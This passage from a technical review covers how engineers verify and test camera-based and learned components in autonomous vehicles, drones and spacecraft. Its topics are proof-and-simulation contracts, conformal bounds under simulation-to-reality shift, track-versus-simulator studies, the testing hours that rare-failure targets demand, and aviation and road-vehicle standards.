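A complete vehicle needs contracts for its brakes and controller as well as its perception, and each may call for a different kind of evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine three:

- tests in simulation, with scenes from a Scenic program and a Clopper-Pearson bound on the probability that the contract holds
- formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean 4 verifies
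- assumptions, such as a sensor manufacturer's stated accuracy, to which the user assigns a probability and a confidence

Each contract has the form "if these assumptions hold, the component guarantees this". If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, because in the worst case their failures never coincide. For example, if perception meets its contract with probability 95% and the brakes meet theirs with probability 99%, both do so with probability at least 94%. The confidence levels of the two bounds multiply if the evidence for each is independent.

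The main example is an emergency braking system that uses the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are accurate. The median lies within the range of those two, so it is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, so the tester can use the whole simulation budget on the other 65%.

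After eight hours of simulation, this method established that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded in 15 minutes. Skipping 35% of the scenes lets the same simulation time cover only about 1.5 times as many, too small a gain to explain this difference, so the two analyses must also differ in which failures they count.

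In a second example, a drone flew along a wall in wind. The proof covered 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81% with the proof and 99.61% without it, at 99.9% confidence. Here the runs saved by the proof can explain the gain. The lower bound requires about 1,770 runs without a failure, and the higher one requires about 3,630. Testing only the remaining 47% of the scenes lets a tester cover roughly twice as many scenes in the same time.

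Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a lot of time. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by Claude Code cannot get a false proof accepted.

The examples do not test a learned perception component. The car's "camera" returns the true distance plus a small random error, and the other sensors are simulated in a similar way. The study also assumes that the sensor guarantees hold, without testing them. If a manufacturer's guarantee is false, the final probability may be too high, although ScenicProver lists every assumption behind a result, so a reader can find the guarantee there.

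### Modelling how the image forms

All these methods treat the camera and network as a black box whose errors engineers have to measure or assume. They can instead model how a scene produces an image and calculate the network's output for that image. This requires no calibration runs, and the result can hold for every state in a given range.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits a scene into objects that move in simple ways. In the Acrobot task, for example, the image shows two linked arms. If the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees and the second's is between 10 and 13, the method calculates upper and lower limits for every pixel. It passes these limits through the controller network to get a range of actions, then uses that range and the system's dynamics to compute the next reachable set.

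The method worked for three standard control tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Calculating the pixel limits for the largest images took 4 seconds for a single pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The sets became looser with every step, and usually with larger images. The method requires a scene that can be divided into known objects, and Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

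Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, model a camera looking at a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign. Standard camera geometry determines which pixels the sign covers from any position. The researchers generated black-and-white images from a grid of 1.58 million camera poses (positions and orientations), and measured the largest error ε of a network that estimates the pose from the image. They then extended the result to the poses between grid points:

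error ≤ ε + η(1 + L₁L₂).

Here η is the grid spacing, L₁ limits how much the image changes when the camera moves, and L₂ limits how much the estimate changes when the image changes. The formula omits a term for different poses that produce the same image, because the researchers found no such pair on the grid. For the road sign, the position bound is 375.4 + 50 × (1 + 0.1651) = 433.7 millimetres, and the rotation bound is 21.8 degrees.

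These bounds are large for a camera between 35 centimetres and 1.5 metres from the sign. The network's median position error was 57 millimetres, compared with 3.7 millimetres for a classical geometric method, but the classical method gave no usable answer for 16% of poses, and its rotation error reached 66 degrees.

The proof also has a gap. Each pixel is either black or white, so an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip one. No finite L₁ can therefore hold for all movements, and the value of 1 that Santa Cruz and colleagues used cannot be correct for very small movements. A sound version would need to limit how many pixels can change between neighbouring grid points. They report that all sampled errors lay within the bounds, but they drew the samples from the grid, so the test does not cover the poses in between. They also tested the method on a real 1,320-frame recording of runway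 markings, and the errors in the 12 frames they show were within the bounds.

Engineers can calculate a conformal bound for any camera and scene where they can measure the true state, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for each individual state. A geometric model can provide that guarantee, but only for the effects it includes. A model of the runway markings alone would omit the aircraft's shadow, which caused errors in TaxiNet on clear afternoons, so engineers relying on a proof based on that model could wrongly conclude that the network was accurate at those times. Calibration runs on clear afternoons would include the shadow's effect, but if they made up less than 5% of all the runs, a 95% bound could still exclude those errors.

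## Whether test results carry over to real use

Geometric proofs and conformal bounds both depend on assumptions about the images a camera will record. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe such assumptions as the bridge between a mathematical result and a deployed system:

(the guarantee holds for the model) ∧ (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for the real system).

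The braking calculation for a car at 40 km/h assumes that the detector reports the pedestrian within half a second and that the car's brakes are as strong as those in the model.

### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance. They gave each assumption one or more labels. Of these labels, 53.8% concerned models and abstractions and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although safety was the most common guarantee. Papers that included a neural network usually treated it as a generic mathematical function and rarely stated conditions specific to networks, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

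The 8.5% does not by itself show that researchers left assumptions out, because a paper about a controller without a camera has no perception to make assumptions about, and many papers may be of this kind. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found that only 31 of 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component or something similar. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have classified some assumptions about sensing, perception and networks under their broad label for abstractions.

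They cite as a good example a paper whose safety proof requires that at most k measurements are missing in any window of m, which a tester can check against a detector's log. They ask researchers to state minimum detection rates and limits on noise, delay and dropped measurements, and to show how the guarantee changes when these limits loosen. Testers could then test whether each limit holds in use, much as Peper and colleagues' Bayesian check does for a new environment.

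### From a simulator to a test track

Anyone who tests a system in simulation assumes that the real system would get the same verdict. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn of false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality and false alarms when it produces failures that wouldn't happen in reality. MAYA's altered image, which stopped fooling the detector after printing and scanning, was similar to a false alarm. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed measured more than one kind of gap between simulation and reality, such as differences in sensor images and in safety outcomes.

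In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce simulated failures on a test track in California. Their car ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving system that detects obstacles by applying neural networks to laser-sensor data. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated. A Scenic program randomly varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

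VerifAI ran 1,294 cases in a simulated copy of the track, and 2% of them violated the specification. The researchers plotted the robustness scores and chose seven cases to repeat with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
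| Safe, surrounded by safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs of cases that the simulator judged unsafe were unsafe on the track, and 14 of the 15 runs of cases it judged safe were safe. If the simulator's verdicts were unrelated to the track results and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If 2% of random cases also failed on the track, 23 runs of random cases would have had only a 37% chance of revealing any failure. Choosing tests well matters because track testing takes a lot of labor. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day completing around 25 runs.

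The study gives only a rough idea of how many simulated failures are real. The 95% confidence interval for five out of eight runs is 24% to 91%, and those eight runs repeated just two cases. The researchers also avoided one group of unsafe cases because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

Individual track runs differed widely from the simulation. In one case, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the dummy in the simulator, farther than in one of the cases surrounded by safe ones. In one track run of the same case, it came within 1.94 metres. In another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Possible reasons include errors in the car's starting position, differences in sensor data, an operator starting the dummy by hand, and the software running on different computers on the track and in the simulator.

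Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. The perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, led to the collision. They do not give causes for the simulated failures, so the agreement between simulation and track covers whether a run was safe, but not necessarily why it failed.

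They then simulated four of the track runs again, using the timings measured on the track. They compared the real and simulated paths using a metric that combines metres and seconds and records the worst deviation. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. If the researchers could prove a limit on this deviation, a simulated run with a safety margin larger than the limit would also be safe on the track. But the largest margin among the seven cases was 3.45 metres, and they conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

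### Simulated and real runs of a small car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), the researchers compared simulated and real runs of a small model car indoors. They tested two driving systems. In the first, a neural network trained on real camera images controlled the car directly. The second was modular: it located obstacles with a depth sensor and a conventional clustering program, then planned a path around them. The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives through a real room while a program draws virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track:

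| System and course | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator created false confidence in the modular system. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded, so perception had caused the real failures. By contrast, all five of the neural network's simulated failures on the same course were false alarms. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator again created false confidence, probably because its fixed visuals hid the change in the background.

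The samples are small. If the modular system had been equally likely to fail in both settings, a difference as large as four failures to none would occur about 8% of the time. For the neural network on the difficult course, the figure is below 1%. The simulator overestimated some failure rates and underestimated others, so multiplying them all by a fixed factor would not make them safe to use. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but it requires a physical car and room, so testers cannot run thousands of tests in parallel as they can in a simulator.

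### A 90% bound on real images

A confidence bound can fail in the same way when testers calibrate it on simulated images. Researchers can measure the effect with SPEED+, a public collection of computer-generated images of a spacecraft and photographs of a physical model. Some of the photographs were taken under diffuse light and others under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used a network that finds 11 known points on the spacecraft. A conformal bound puts a disk around each point, and the method then accepts every pose that fits all the disks. The bound covers an image if the true pose is among them. The researchers calibrated it on synthetic images, and also on synthetic images that another network had altered to resemble the photographs. The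 table gives the share of photographs covered:

| Target | Synthetic, diffuse light | Synthetic, harsh light | Altered, diffuse light | Altered, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

The 90% bound is the error score that about 90% of synthetic images stay below. The network makes larger errors on photographs, so fewer of them stay below it. The loss has a limit:

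coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d,

where 1 − α is the target and d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of error scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Under harsh light, the 70% bound covered about 70% of synthetic images but only 1.5% of photographs, so d must be at least about 0.68. For a 90% target, the formula then guarantees no more than 22% coverage. The measured 66% was much better, because the formula allows for the worst case.

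The system can detect an error when no pose fits all the disks. But with the 90% synthetic bound, 18.1% of the harshly lit photographs produced a plausible-looking set of poses that did not include the true one.

The loss can be much greater with another network. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, tested a simpler estimator on the same collection. After its last layers were trained on synthetic images, regions meant to contain 90% of rotation errors contained only 9–15% under harsh light and 21–38% under diffuse light. For one version, restoring 90% coverage under harsh light would require a region containing about 78% of all possible orientations, which would be valid but useless for navigation.

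### Reweighting, widening and monitoring

If calibration and real use contain the same kinds of images in different proportions, testers can reweight the past errors, as in importance sampling. Dolgov points out that this requires the two distributions to overlap, and that synthetic and real images barely do. For example, if no synthetic image contains a realistic lens flare, testers cannot use reweighting to estimate how large the network's errors are when one appears.

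*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) gives more weight to past errors from situations close to the current one. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of past case i and dᵢ is the distance between its error distribution and the current one. If half the weight falls on cases at distance 0.02 and half on cases at distance 0.10, the loss is at most 6 percentage points. The method concerns errors in predicting how a system moves, and it assumes that these errors change gradually. Perception errors may jump when the sun suddenly shines into the lens.

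Chenni and colleagues' altered images make up most of the loss without any labelled photographs, because changing a picture's appearance leaves the known pose correct. But the disks become much larger. In the examples shown for the 90% target, their median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The result also has no formal guarantee, and the setting was favourable because the network that altered the images was trained on the test photographs, without their labels.

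Testers can also widen the bound to allow for a stated amount of shift. If the distance between the distributions is at most ε, they can aim for coverage of 1 − α + ε on the calibration data. To guarantee 90% coverage with ε = 0.05, they use the 95% bound. Once ε reaches 0.1, they would need 100% coverage, which no finite bound guarantees. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses this kind of allowance when predicting whether a running system will violate its specification.

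The real shift can be too large for widened bounds to handle. In the case studies in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), the estimated distance always exceeded the largest allowance that a 90% target permits, even for data that were supposed to match the calibration set. Both the standard and the widened bounds missed 90% coverage in nearly all cases.

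Engineers can also measure the gap between a simulator and the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on this gap for every state and control input, with a stated probability. It uses the union bound to add up the risks for the separate parts of the state. The limit covers differences in how a vehicle moves, but not in how a pedestrian appears on camera.

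Some methods widen the bound during use after each miss. They need the true answer soon after each estimate, which a spacecraft in orbit usually cannot get. A car sometimes can, for example when its radar later measures the distance to an obstacle that the camera detected first. But if every sensor misses a pedestrian, the method has no record of the error and cannot widen the bound. Dolgov also tried updating the network's internal statistics with unlabelled photographs. The rotation errors became smaller, but coverage under harsh light rose only to 11–20%.

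A monitor can warn that conditions have changed. With altered calibration images and a 90% target, Chenni and colleagues could flag a little over half of the remaining failures because no pose fitted. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) note in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a monitor may detect weak brakes but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop or avoid hazardous conditions. Engineers need to design and verify that response too.

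### Three billion hours without a failure

Even a perfect match between testing and use would leave the problem of very rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the formula for tests without failures gives the number of failure-free hours T that testers need to support a rate below λ at 95% confidence:

T ≥ 3.0/λ.

Aviation regulators commonly require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand systems running continuously would need 34 years. A test plan that allowed one failure would need 4.7 billion hours. Butler and Finelli made this argument for safety-critical software in 1993, and Kalra and Paddock made a similar one for self-driving cars in 2016.

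The numbers for driving are smaller but still large. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 130 million kilometres, a self-driving system would need to drive about 390 million kilometres without a fatal crash to support the claim that its rate is lower. Lambertenghi and colleagues also say in their survey that hundreds of millions of kilometres are needed, and that software changes can require new evidence.

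A fleet may be able to verify a less demanding target, such as Leahy and colleagues' example of fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. A thousand cars, each driving 12 daylight hours a day, could complete the required three million hours in about eight months. But the trial would expose passengers and other road users to an unverified system. If the system's true rate were ten accidents per million hours, the expected number of accidents during the trial would be 30.

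Simulation avoids this danger, and importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. However, the formula for distribution shift also applies to failure rates, so the real probability of failure in an hour may exceed the simulated probability by as much as the distance between the distributions of simulated and real hours. To establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours by simulation, testers would have to show that this distance is below one in a billion. They could not show this by comparing samples without billions of real hours, because a smaller sample would probably not include a dangerous situation that occurs once in a billion hours.

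### How much proofs of other components save

Leahy and colleagues propose dividing a system-level target into requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system. If engineers can prove that some of these parts work, they have less to establish by sampling, though how much less depends on what they prove.

If four components equally share a limit of one failure per billion hours, each may fail only once in four billion hours. Supporting that claim for one component takes 12 billion hours of testing. If engineers prove that three of the components never fail, the fourth, perception, can use the entire limit. Its test then takes three billion hours, which is still far too long.

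A proof reduces testing more if it shows that perception errors are harmless in most situations. Suppose they can cause an accident only when a pedestrian is near the car's path, which happens in 1% of driving hours. Perception must then make fewer than one dangerous error per ten million of those hours, and showing this requires 30 million hours of testing with pedestrians nearby. Collecting them through ordinary driving would take three billion hours, so the proof reduces testing only if testers can create such situations on a track or in a simulator. They must also know that the 1% is right and that the staged situations resemble real ones. In Vin and colleagues' drone example, the proof covered 53% of scenes and roughly halved the testing. Reducing three billion hours to 3,000 would require a proof that covers all but one hour in a million.

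Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed much further. Suppose engineers prove that the car is safe as long as either of two perception components works. If each component fails in one of every 31,600 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Supporting the failure rate for each component takes only about 95,000 hours of testing.

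But if the second component fails in one in a thousand of the hours when the first one fails, the joint failure rate is 32 times too high. To rule this out by sampling, testers must show that the second fails in fewer than one in 31,600 of those hours. They need about 95,000 failures of the first component, with no failure of the second in the same hours. The first component fails once every 31,600 hours, so collecting that many failures takes three billion hours.

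Engineers can make shared failures less likely by using different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, and can deliberately create conditions that make one of them fail. These tests provide evidence about the causes the engineers have thought of. Neither the proof nor the two component tests can establish that no other shared cause matters, so that claim is an engineering judgement.

### Aviation and road-vehicle guidance

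Under aviation standards for conventional software, developers must trace each requirement to lines of code, which is impossible for behaviour a network has learned from data. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its planned standard for machine learning is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 and described it as a process standard, so it covers how developers build and check a system as well as the final test results. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE has scheduled some supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, for June 2027.

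In a 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes an approach called "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and remains stable. For road vehicles, under ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, developers provide a structured argument that a system containing AI is safe enough. Under either approach, a proof or a failure bound can be one piece of evidence, but developers also have to justify its assumptions and test distribution.

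Interviews suggest that carmakers already combine different kinds of evidence, though mostly without proofs. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners described testing in simulation, with real hardware, on test tracks and on public roads, and said that a simulator adequate for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. Their reasons for ending a test phase included scenario coverage, mileage targets, certification results and engineering experience. None reported an established way to decide when scenario coverage is sufficient, and one said that it remains difficult to define "safe enough".

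None of the practices they described included solvers or formal proofs. Seven of the nine were contacts of the researchers or their industry partners, so the study cannot show how rare such methods are in industry. The track study involved LG Electronics and the TaxiNet work involved Boeing, but both were research projects.

One engineer told Song and colleagues that a network may behave differently after developers convert and compress it for the vehicle's smaller computer. A proof about the original network, or its measured failure rate, may not apply to the converted one, so testers need to check the version that the vehicle will run.
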